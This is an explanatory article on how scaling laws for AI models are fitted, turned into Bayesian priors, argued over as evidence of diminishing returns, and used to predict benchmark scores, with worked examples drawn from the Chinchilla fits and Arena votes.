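# Using Scaling Laws to Set Expectations for AI Capabilities, and Updating Them on New Results

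## What is a scaling law, and how does it become a prior?

A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates an AI model's performance to its size, training data or training compute. Researchers train a series of models of increasing scale, measure each one's performance, and find the curve that best fits the measurements. AI developers extend these curves to plan training runs they can afford only once. Forecasters extend them to state what result they expect from an evaluation, and how far off they might be, before the result is known. That statement is a prior, which gives them something definite to revise when the result arrives.

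### Size, compute, loss and post-training

Most of this work concerns large language models, programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece. A model's parameters are the numbers it uses to compute its predictions, and its size, N, is how many parameters it has. Training adjusts the parameters using text cut into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and D is the number of training tokens. Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimated about six operations per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP to train.

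Loss is the model's average error in predicting text, so lower is better. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next (Foster, *LLM Scaling Laws*, lecture slides). Base-2 logarithms give the loss in bits, which Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* explains as the number of yes-no questions needed to arrive at the answer. The losses below are in nats, which use natural logarithms. A loss of 1.97 nats means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens was about 14%.

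After the text-prediction stage, developers usually train a model further, for instance on sample answers or with rewards for good ones. This post-training can change how the model behaves and what it is good at without changing its size, so a curve fitted to text-prediction loss does not cover these changes.

### The power law and the logarithmic law

The usual curve for loss is a power law with a floor:

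L(C) = E + A·C^(−a)

L(C) is the loss of a model trained with compute C. E is the floor, the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute because text is never fully predictable. The loss above the floor is often called the excess loss, and A sets its size. The exponent a sets how fast the excess loss shrinks. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) states that a tenfold increase in the input (here, compute) multiplies excess loss by 10^(−a). Plotted against compute with both axes logarithmic, excess loss falls along a straight line with slope −a.

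Kaplan and colleagues fitted curves of this kind to models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, but without the constant E, so their curves had no floor. Their compute exponent was about 0.050, which means that a tenfold increase in compute cut the total loss by about 11%. They saw no flattening at the upper end of their data, though they wrote that the curve had to flatten before the loss reached zero. Later groups added E because it improved the fit, according to *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024).

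Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, then trained over 400 models and split the reducible loss in two:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The N term is the penalty for limited model size, and the D term is the penalty for limited training data. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times larger trained on 1.8 times as many tokens, while Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how quickly training steps shrink. The 2020 experiments used one schedule for all models, which made shorter training runs perform worse than they could have. To test their curve, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same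 compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, and Chinchilla did better on a large range of tasks. Even when a curve is smooth across many tenfold increases in scale, its forecasts can still depend on quirks of one training method.

For scores other than loss, researchers often fit a logarithmic law:

P = p + b·log10(C)

P is the performance measure, for example a percentage of correct answers. The slope b is the number of points gained for each tenfold increase in compute, so with b = 2, moving from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP adds four points. The constant p is the score the line gives at C = 1. Because no real model has C = 1, researchers often shift the input so that p is the score of an average model. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024) did this, with model size in place of compute. The line rises without limit, so when P is a percentage, which cannot exceed 100, the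 law can hold only over a limited range. Both formulas describe the effect of multiplying the input, and whether they show diminishing returns depends on the unit.

### Prior, posterior and likelihood ratio

A prior is the probability, or the range of values with probabilities, that a person holds before seeing a result. The posterior is the same belief after the person has taken the result into account. Between them stands the likelihood ratio: how much more probable the result is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is true. Bayes' rule connects the three. Yudkowsky, So8res and Church, in *Probability notation for Bayes' rule*, give the form that uses odds:

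P(H | r) / P(K | r) = [P(H) / P(K)] × [P(r | H) / P(r | K)]

H and K are the rival hypotheses, r is the result, and the vertical bar means "given that". In words, the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio.

Arbital's *Introduction to Bayes' rule* uses a medical example. One patient in five has a disease, so the prior odds of sick to healthy are 1:4. A test is positive for 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones, so the likelihood ratio of a positive result is 3:1. Multiplying the two gives odds of 3:4 after a positive test, which is a probability of 3/7, or about 43%. Counting patients gives the same answer. Out of 100 patients, 18 of the 20 sick and 24 of the 80 healthy test positive, so 18 of the 42 who test positive are sick. A positive test more than doubles the probability of illness, but the patient is still more likely to be healthy than sick.

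A future loss or test score can take many values, so its prior is a probability distribution over a range. The rule works the same way for any two values in that range.

### Four steps from a curve to a prior

To get a prior from a scaling law, a forecaster fits the curve, chooses the future input, reads off a central value, and widens the range around it to allow for errors in the fit and in the curve's form. For example, a forecaster could start from Chinchilla and predict the loss of a model trained the same way with 100 times the compute.

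**Fitting the curve** means searching for the values of E, A, B, α and β that bring the formula closest to the measured losses. Hoffmann and colleagues started the search from a grid of initial guesses and used an error measure that limits the influence of outlying runs. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) makes each fit conditional on one architecture family, one distribution of training data and one training recipe. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem.

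The search itself can also go wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the Chinchilla data points from a published figure and refitted the formula. They obtained a floor of 1.82, compared with 1.69 in the original, along with α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. A lead Chinchilla author confirmed that the original optimiser had stopped too early. When size and data grow in the best proportion, the two-part formula reduces to L(C) with exponent a = αβ/(α + β), which is about 0.178 for the refit.

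**The forecaster chooses the future input.** "A hundred times the compute" is a forecast too, and it leaves open how the developer divides that compute between model size and training data. The refit gives a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. Many developers now deliberately go far above that, because a small model trained for longer is cheap to run, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Such a model has a higher loss than the best curve gives for its compute. Misjudging the total compute matters less in this example, because an error of a factor of three in either direction moves the forecast loss by only about 0.015.

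The refit gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.974, of which 0.157 is excess. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the excess by about 0.66, so a hundredfold increase would reduce it to 0.069, for a central forecast of 1.886. The average chance given to the right token would rise from about 14% to about 15%. The scaling law doesn't predict how this would change the model's abilities.

The table compares this forecast with two alternatives as size and data grow equally. The first is the original Chinchilla fit with its unrounded values, and the second is a logarithmic line through the refit's first two values.

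| Compute, in multiples of Chinchilla's | Refit by Besiroglu and colleagues | Original fit by Hoffmann and colleagues | Logarithmic line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.974 | 1.921 | 1.974 |
| 10 | 1.921 | 1.854 | 1.921 |
| 100 | 1.886 | 1.806 | 1.868 |
| 1,000 | 1.863 | 1.773 | 1.816 |

**The range should be wider than a single fit suggests.** At 100 times the compute, the two Chinchilla fits differ by 0.080, almost as much as the whole improvement of 0.088 that the refit predicts. The original fit was faulty, so this gap overstates how much sound fits would disagree, but nobody published the fault for two years. The original paper also reported very little uncertainty, giving an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that governs how fast the best model size grows with compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such a narrow interval would have required some 600,000 training runs,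 and their own interval was about 50 times wider. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the check from the published figure and also found the interval more than forty times too narrow, but confirmed that model size and data should grow together.

Many different curves can fit the same training runs about equally well. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, applied the standard fitting procedure to four published sets of training runs, then searched for other parameter values that matched the data at least as well. When extended to 300 times the largest compute in each set, the curves differed by a factor of between 14 and 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. Part of that spread came from poor optimisation, since the standard fits had errors 2% to 180% above the minimum. But better optimisation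 does not remove the problem. On synthetic data, two fits certified to lie within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of 74.6. Forecasts of the loss itself differ less. With an exponent of 0.178, a fourteenfold gap in compute corresponds to a factor of about 1.6 in excess loss.

The range should also widen the further the forecast extrapolates. An error of 0.02 in the exponent shifts the excess loss by about 10% after two tenfold increases in compute and about 20% after four, because the exponent multiplies the logarithm of compute. Zhao and Ren add that uncertainty about the floor and any change in training method or data would add to this error.

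The formula itself may also be wrong. In the table, the logarithmic line and the power law agree exactly at the first two points, but at 1,000 times the compute the line falls just below the floor that the power law never reaches. A forecaster with only those two measurements could not tell the curves apart. Real data show a similar weakness. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula fits its own data well but predicts larger models less accurately as the gap in compute increases.

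The best guide to the width is the size of past errors in such forecasts. Bryant and Liu held out roughly the top tenth of runs by compute in several published data sets, fitted the Chinchilla formula to the rest, and predicted the held-out losses. The typical error was 2.3% on the Chinchilla data and 9.8% on another set. At a loss of 1.89, an error of 2.3% is about 0.04, half the predicted improvement. Most of those tests extrapolated less than a hundredfold, so a forecaster might reasonably choose a standard deviation of 0.05. If the distribution is normal, 80% of the probability lies between 1.82 and 1.95. The 0.05 is a judgement, and another forecaster could defend 0.08.

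An error band around the fitted curve is too narrow for predicting a new model's result, because it shows where the curve might lie but omits the scatter of individual models around it. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) built 95% prediction intervals for benchmark scores and found that their width came mainly from this variation between models, and less from estimation error. The same paper criticises earlier work for reporting predicted scores without a range, and *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) makes the same criticism of methods for extrapolating scaling curves.

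### Why a curve without a range is not a prior

A forecaster who expects exactly 1.886 has put all the probability on one number. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, every other value then starts at odds of zero, and zero times any likelihood ratio is still zero, so no result could move the forecaster to another value. In practice people do change their minds after a large miss, but without a stated range they decide how surprised to be only after seeing the result.

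Suppose the new model's loss turns out to be 1.95. If the prior has a standard deviation of 0.01, this result is more than six standard deviations from the forecast, and the forecaster should suspect the curve or the measurement. If the standard deviation is 0.05, about one result in ten would be at least that high, so the result is weak evidence that the curve is wrong.

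## Does a scaling law imply diminishing returns?

A scaling law does not always imply diminishing returns. When loss falls as a power law in compute, each additional unit of compute reduces it by less than the one before. When a score rises as a power law in compute, returns shrink if the exponent is below 1, stay constant if it equals 1, and grow if it is above 1. All of these curves are straight lines on logarithmic axes, so forecasters who accept the same fit can still disagree about whether it shows diminishing returns.

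### Why the exponent matters

Returns diminish when each further unit of input adds less output than the one before. For the reducible part of the loss, L = A·C^(−a), one more unit of compute lowers the loss by about a·A·C^(−a−1), which shrinks as C grows for any positive a. The reductions could hardly stay constant, since equal reductions would eventually take the loss below its floor.

If a score P rises with compute C as P = k·C^b, one more unit of compute adds about b·k·C^(b−1). As compute increases, this gain shrinks if b is below 1, stays constant if b equals 1, and grows if b is above 1. On log-log axes, all three cases are straight lines, so only the slope, b, shows whether returns diminish.

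Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) defines accuracy as the reciprocal of the loss, so accuracy rises as the loss falls. With the exponent of 0.050 that Kaplan and colleagues measured, accuracy grows as the 0.05 power of compute, far below the threshold of 1. The compute needed therefore grows as the 20th power of the accuracy wanted, so halving the loss, which doubles accuracy, takes 2²⁰ (about a million) times as much compute.

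The million-fold figure depends on a curve without a floor. With the refitted Chinchilla exponent of 0.178, halving the loss above the floor takes about 49 times the compute. But this lowers the total loss only from 1.974 to about 1.896, and the total can never halve because the floor is 1.82.

Whether returns diminish also depends on how output is measured. If accuracy rises as the 0.05 power of compute, then accuracy raised to the 20th power rises in proportion to compute, and accuracy raised to the 40th power shows increasing returns. Nobody would choose those as measures of quality, but the models and training runs are the same. So a claim about returns has to specify the measure of output as well as the input.

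### Power and logarithmic laws in numbers

The table shows how three measures change over three tenfold increases in compute. The loss has an exponent of 0.05 and starts at 1. The logarithmic score starts at an arbitrary 50 points and gains 2 for each tenfold increase. Brackets give the change from the row above.

| Compute | Reducible loss | Reciprocal of that loss | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
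| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 50 |
| 10 | 0.891 (−0.109) | 1.122 (+0.122) | 52 (+2) |
| 100 | 0.794 (−0.097) | 1.259 (+0.137) | 54 (+2) |
| 1,000 | 0.708 (−0.086) | 1.413 (+0.154) | 56 (+2) |

Each tenfold increase cuts the reducible loss by about 11%, so the absolute reduction shrinks each time. The logarithmic score rises by the same 2 points at every step, while the reciprocal of the loss rises by slightly more than it did the time before. Someone who measures returns per tenfold increase could therefore call them diminishing, constant or increasing, depending on the column.

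The gains per unit of compute shrink in all three columns, because the steps use 9, 90 and 900 extra units. The loss falls by 0.012 per unit in the first step and 0.0011 in the second, about one-eleventh as much. The logarithmic score gains 0.22 points per unit in the first step and 0.022 in the second, because the same 2-point gain takes ten times as much compute.

As with the Chinchilla fit, a logarithmic line through the first two loss values eventually diverges from the power law. Here the line reaches zero after a little more than nine tenfold increases, when about 35% of the initial reducible loss still remains under the power law.

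OpenAI published a chart showing that the accuracy of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute on a hard school mathematics contest. Each equal gain in accuracy therefore required multiplying compute by roughly the same factor. Forethought points out that computer scientists usually treat needing exponentially more resources for linear gains as a sign that a method will not scale.

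### Four meanings of the phrase

Much of the disagreement comes from people using "diminishing returns" to mean different things. The phrase can mean less gain per unit of compute, per dollar, or per tenfold increase, or it can mean less gain than the fitted curve predicted.

A scaling law by itself implies that each additional unit of compute brings a smaller gain than the last, both for any falling loss and for any rising score with an exponent below 1.

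**Less gain per dollar** also depends on prices. If the price of compute is fixed, it is the same as less gain per unit of compute. An older estimate from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, is that raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the pass rate of AI-written programs from about 65% to about 75%, which works out to $9 million per percentage point. If the next tenfold increase also added ten points, each would cost $90 million.

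Prices fall over time, though. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimated that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That estimate covers levels already reached, so it doesn't show that the next level is cheap relative to the last one. Forethought makes a similar point about better algorithms, which reduce the compute needed at every level of performance but don't change the shape of the curve. By the estimates it cites, they cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 3 each year. Combined with fourfold annual growth in actual compute, this gives a 12-fold annual increase in effective compute, which at an exponent of 0.05 cuts reducible loss by about 12% a year. Progress can therefore look steady over time even though each step takes far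 more compute than the last.

**Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before**, but the gain in the logarithmic score does not shrink. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues from the shrinking gains in loss that even companies that scale their models exponentially faster than others will eventually have little advantage in capabilities. How soon this happens depends heavily on the exponent. Suppose that two developers start level, and that one multiplies its compute by 10 each year and the other by about 3.2. The gap in reducible loss widens for 12 years before it starts to close if the exponent is 0.05, but for only a little over three years if it is 0.178. The argument also requires differences in loss to track differences in capability, and the paper offers benchmark data and theoretical models in support of that.

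In *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, Gwern, an independent writer on AI, prefers to define the phrase as **a result worse than an extrapolation of the known power laws**, because, he argues, returns have diminished all along.

Gwern had made the same case in November 2024, in the comments under the economist Scott Sumner's Econlib post *the importance of diminishing returns*. Sumner had argued that someone who reads 100 good economics textbooks will not know ten times as much as someone who reads 10, and had cited a Bloomberg report that Orion, a new OpenAI model, had fallen short of the company's hopes. Gwern replied that AI developers had long since quantified the effect Sumner described and used it to plan their models. The rumours about Orion mattered, he wrote, because they suggested that something had gone wrong "above and beyond the predicted power law diminishing returns of data".

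### Which meaning should surprise a forecaster

A forecaster who already believes the scaling law should be surprised only by a shortfall against the curve. Suppose the forecaster expects a reducible loss of 0.794 after a hundredfold increase in compute, and the new model scores exactly that. The last 90 units of compute reduced the loss by less than the first 9 added, but the law predicted this, so the result gives no reason to doubt it. A loss of 0.85 would count against the law, and how strongly would depend on the range the forecaster had put around 0.794.

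Before revising the forecast, the forecaster should check how much compute the developer added. If the increase was tenfold, the curve predicts a loss of 0.891, so 0.85 is better than expected. Gwern raised this possibility about the 2024 rumours. By Forethought's figures, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before, so a successor to GPT-4 with only ten times its compute would look like a smaller advance.

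His other explanations are that the training run might have failed, or it might have gone normally but reduced the loss by less than expected. The loss might also have fallen as predicted while scores on harder tests did not improve, or those scores might have risen while users found the model no more useful. Only an unexpectedly high loss after a sound training run is evidence against the scaling law for loss. Flat test scores or unimpressed users would instead be evidence against the forecaster's assumptions about how lower loss translates into usefulness.

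Some well-known claims of diminishing returns aren't based on a scaling curve. Marcus's *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns* (April 2024) compared successive releases on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and found large jumps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4, then little change from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo. He acknowledged that scores near 100% have no room to rise, so he looked for the same pattern in a word puzzle where models were still well below the maximum score. But compute doesn't increase by a fixed amount with each release. Without knowing how much more GPT-4 Turbo used than GPT-4, a forecaster can't tell whether a small gain was below the curve or on it. A general plateau didn't follow, either. In July 2026, Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* reported that an AI model had disproved the Jacobian conjecture,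 an 87-year-old problem in mathematics.

### How value can rise while gains in loss shrink

Users often get value only when a whole task succeeds, so shrinking improvements in loss can produce growing improvements in usefulness. Suppose a job has 100 steps, a model has a 5% chance of failing at each step, and one failure ruins the job. The model then completes about 0.6% of such jobs. If the failure rate fell in proportion to the reducible loss in the table, three successive tenfold increases in compute would raise the share to 1.0%, 1.7% and 2.7%. Each increase adds more completed jobs than the last, even though it lowers the loss by less. The proportionality is an assumption, and real tasks need not follow it.

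There is some evidence that models keep getting more useful as their loss nears its lower limit. A comment under *a quick note on ai scaling asymptotes* describes experiments in which researchers adapted a generative model (one trained to produce data such as images) to classification, and its classification performance kept improving as the generative loss approached that limit.

*Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, from Notes from the Circus, quotes a much stronger claim by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. He writes that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that the value of linear gains in intelligence is "super-exponential". On this account, each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. If each such gain multiplies value by m, then value grows as resources to the power log₁₀(m). Returns in value diminish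 if m is below 10 and increase if it is above. Super-exponential growth means that m keeps rising without limit, so returns would eventually be increasing. The quoted passages give no estimate of m.

Notes from the Circus objects that "linearly increasing intelligence" means nothing without a scale on which equal steps are equal amounts of intelligence, and nobody has established one. This is a serious objection to the formula, but a weaker one to a claim stated in dollars and FLOP, as Forethought's version is, because both have units. If revenue rises more than proportionally with spending on compute, returns to investment increase, which would help explain why a few companies each invest as much as they can.

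Intelligence could also bring diminishing returns. Noahpinion collects arguments for this, including Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's view that human performance in many fields, such as forecasting elections, is already close to the limit set by chance. These arguments are about what a smarter system can achieve, while a scaling law describes how a measured score changes with compute, so either could be true without the other. Noahpinion adds that even if the limit is real, more computers can run more copies of a system, so total output can keep growing after each copy has stopped improving.

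### Measuring returns with Arena votes

User votes are a closer measure of a model's value than loss is. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a user enters a prompt, sees answers from two models, and picks one, declares a tie or marks both as bad before learning the models' names. Andrey Fradkin, co-host of the podcast Justified Posteriors, used these votes as his evidence in *Measuring Diminishing Returns to LLM Intelligence*, published on 27 July 2026.

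Arena's data suit this purpose well. Notes on a conference talk from AI Engineer (2026) report more than 5.5 million text votes since 2023, and point out that a relative preference has no fixed ceiling, unlike a benchmark score, which was the problem that troubled Marcus. Arena converts votes into ratings on a scale where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. If every tenfold increase in compute added 100 points, the odds of beating a fixed rival would grow as the 0.25 power of compute. Each tenfold increase would then add the same number of points, but each added unit of compute would add less than the one before. However, a vote doesn't record how much better the winner was, so a user who barely prefers one answer counts the same as a user who finds the other useless.

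Users' standards also change, which makes it hard to use these votes to measure returns over time. Rzeczpospolita's *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?*, a Polish newspaper article, reports a study by Zihan Chen, Di Zhu and Lei Nico Zheng of more than 1.2 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. When the same two unchanged models were compared over time, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Across the whole site the share barely moved, from 19.4% to 20.6%, because better models arrived as users became harder to please. Treating that share as a measure of value would suggest that a year of progress had brought users nothing. Comparing two answers to the same prompt avoids much of this problem, since one person judges both at the same time, but the analyst still has to decide how to treat the growing number of votes without a winner.

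The site also changes. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* traces part of a shift in scores to a new interface that lets people continue with a fresh pair of models after voting. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, criticised private testing before release and the overfitting of models to the site. If developers tune newer models to win votes, ratings will rise faster than usefulness and hide real diminishing returns. Arena replied that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, and that the 112% gain the critics attributed to training on Arena data was measured on a separate 500-question test that used an AI judge and no human votes.

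Small gaps at the top of the ranking are weak evidence for or against diminishing returns. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* describes an analysis in which removing 2 of 57,477 votes changed which model came first. Removing two votes could easily change a claim that the newest leader has barely improved on the last one, though it would hardly affect a trend fitted across dozens of models.

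## How well does a scaling law predict what a model can do?

A scaling law predicts a model's loss much more reliably than its score on a particular task. Some forecasts of task scores have been accurate, including several that OpenAI registered before GPT-4 finished training. But *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. How much a forecaster can trust a curve depends on the task, how far it is extrapolated, and whether developers still train models the way they did when the curve was fitted.

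### From compute to loss to a score

Forecasters usually predict a task score in two steps. They first extend the curve from compute to loss, as in the Chinchilla example, and then use a second curve to convert the predicted loss into a score. To get the second curve, they fit a straight line or an S-shaped curve to the losses and task scores of existing models. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) describes how the developers of Llama 3 did this for multiple-choice tests. They first predicted the loss on the correct answers alone, then used an S-shaped curve to convert that loss into a percentage score.

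Both steps add error. Suppose the link for a four-choice test is

score = 25 + 75 / (1 + e^(20(L − 1.90)))

Guessing gives 25%, and a model with a loss of 1.90 scores halfway between guessing and a perfect score. These numbers are invented, but the losses below come from the earlier example. Chinchilla, with a loss of 1.974, would score 39%, and the model with 100 times the compute, with a forecast loss of 1.886, would score 68%. Moving that forecast loss by its standard deviation of 0.05 in either direction gives scores from 50% to 84%. The link between loss and score could also be wrong. If the midpoint is really 1.87, the forecast score falls to 57% even when the loss forecast is exactly right. Small models don't help much in locating the midpoint, because they score close to 25% wherever it is.

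The link between loss and ability also assumes that models with equal loss are equally capable. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that this holds across changes in model size and architecture, as long as the training data stay the same. When the data differ, which model looks better at a given loss can depend on the text used to measure loss. Lourie and colleagues used a question-answering task called CoQA to compare models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama. At a given loss, the RedPajama models looked better when loss was measured on C4, and the C4 models looked better when it was measured on computer code.

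Average loss also hides which tokens a model predicts well. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that no simple formula fits every task, and instead uses a neural network to predict accuracy from the losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the network predicted accuracy 44% better than S-shaped curves did.

### Score ceilings and sudden-looking gains

A percentage score has a floor at the guessing level and a ceiling at 100%, or somewhat less if some questions are ambiguous or the answer key has errors. A tenfold increase in compute therefore adds few points near the guessing level, many in the middle, and few near the top. Once the leading models approach the ceiling, the test no longer separates them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) states that leading benchmarks often reach this point within two years of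 release.

When a benchmark score is close to 100%, the error in percentage points can make a forecast look more accurate than it was. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU. A forecast of 80% would have been 6.4 points too low, but it would have predicted about 47% more wrong answers than GPT-4 gave.

All-or-nothing scoring, as in the earlier 100-step job, can also make steady improvement look sudden. Suppose a task takes 30 steps and each tenfold increase in compute halves the error rate per step.

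| Compute | Mistakes per 100 steps | Tasks completed | Negative natural logarithm of that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.1% | 6.69 |
| 10 | 10 | 4.2% | 3.16 |
| 100 | 5 | 21.5% | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 46.8% | 0.76 |
| 10,000 | 1.25 | 68.6% | 0.38 |
| 100,000 | 0.625 | 82.9% | 0.19 |

The mistake rate falls at the same pace throughout. On a test of 100 such tasks, the first model would probably complete none, so a researcher who tried only the first and fourth models would see a jump from 0% to about 47%. The figures in the last column change more regularly, roughly halving from each model to the next, so they fall along a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes. Longer tasks make the jump steeper. Interconnects calculates that over 1,000 steps, raising reliability from 99.9% to 99.99% per step lifts the success rate from 36.8% to about 90%.

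Researchers call abilities that seem to appear abruptly at some scale "emergent", and they disagree about how many really do. Some jumps come from the scoring, as in the table, and some from testing too few models. But *Small-Scale Experiments* concludes that better metrics remove only part of the irregularity, so a forecaster can't assume that every apparent jump reflects smooth improvement.

### Forecasts that worked

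The best-known successful prediction is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after training began, OpenAI used models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's internal code. The actual loss was very close to the prediction.

Before training ended, the company also registered forecasts for HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It forecast the average logarithm of the pass rate, which follows roughly the same pattern as the last column of the table. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six difficulty groups by how well smaller models did on them. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate. The forecasts for the other five were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest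 group.

OpenAI made this thousandfold extrapolation under favourable conditions. It controlled the training method and had complete information about the smaller models. It also restricted the fit to problems that every model used in the fit could solve at least once in a large number of attempts. That excludes problems the small models can't solve at all, which are often the ones a forecaster most wants to know about. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, the same report shows that accuracy fell as the smaller models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolation would have predicted the wrong direction of change.

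Outsiders rarely have the money to train a series of models, so some use models that others have released. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) describes earlier work in which Owen fitted scaling curves to public models from different families. This approach is difficult because two developers can get quite different abilities from the same compute.

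Ruan and colleagues dealt with this by replacing compute with measures of general capability. They collected standard benchmark scores for 77 models from 21 families. Three weighted combinations of those scores accounted for about 97% of the variation between models, and the first alone accounted for nearly 80%. Within a family, the first combination rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. They then used an S-shaped curve to relate the three combinations to performance on a harder task.

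For the main test, the team fitted its curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2 7B (8.4 × 10²² FLOP) and predicted the results of 30 larger ones. It tested four tasks that earlier researchers had called emergent. The two arithmetic tasks needed a lower cutoff because too many of the 47 models had already mastered them. The curves predicted the larger models' results well, and much better than curves based on compute did. The team reports that the formulas it published in May 2024 also worked for 20 models released afterwards, including Llama 3.1 405B.

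This is good evidence that performance on a hard task can be predicted from performance on easier ones. The evidence is weaker for agent tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions, because the held-out models were only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and only GPT-4 on the other. The method also needs scores from the model being predicted, so forecasting a model that doesn't exist yet still requires predicting its general capability, which brings back the uncertainty about compute and training methods.

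An average over tasks is easier to predict, but less useful to a forecaster who cares about one particular task. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2024) predicted the average error over 17 tasks for models trained with more than 20 times the compute of those used in the fit.

### Why multiple-choice scores resist prediction

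Predicting the probability that a model gives to the right answer is not enough to predict its score on a multiple-choice test. The model's answer is usually the option to which it gives the highest probability, so the score also depends on how the rest of the probability is split among the wrong options. If a model gives 40% to the right answer out of four, it is correct when the wrong answers get 20% each, but wrong when one of them gets 50%.

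*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely models' results on each question track compute under different scoring methods, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. When the score was the logarithm of the probability of the right answer, about 90% of questions on ARC Challenge, a school science test, had a correlation with compute above 0.75. Only 40% did when the score was the right answer's share of the probability given to the listed options. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the correlations further, and the other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

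Giving partial credit didn't solve the problem, since the Brier score, which takes account of the probability a model gives each option, tracked compute no better than the right answer's share of the probability did. Shifts in probability between wrong answers also don't cancel out over many questions, because a shift affects accuracy only when some wrong answer has enough probability to compete with the right one. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probabilities of the wrong answers as well. It is unclear whether this would work, because for a given probability on the right answer, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

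### The 2025 dispute over single tasks

Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from Gadre and colleagues' data. Scores closely followed a simple curve on 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, performance fell with scale, rose and fell, showed no trend, was too noisy to use, or rose suddenly.

The trend on the same task could also differ between laboratories. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, went up and down in the data of Gadre and colleagues but followed a clean curve in a second collection. The two projects used different architectures, question formats and numbers of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-no questions, showed no trend in the second collection, but only because the models there covered too narrow a range of losses.

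The 39% is a rough guide at best. It comes from one set of experiments, and Lourie and colleagues counted a sudden improvement as a failure even where an S-shaped curve would fit, because such curves are hard to extrapolate. They limit their conclusion to current practice and expect that better techniques might improve the figure.

Krajewski and colleagues, most of them at Apple, challenged the view that task scores are unreliable. They skipped the loss and fitted scores directly to compute with

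−log(Q) = A / C^α

where Q is the share of correct answers, adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests, and A and α are fitted separately for each benchmark. This is the pattern in the last column of the table above. Their data came from 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Over twelve benchmarks the average error was 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on a science quiz to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

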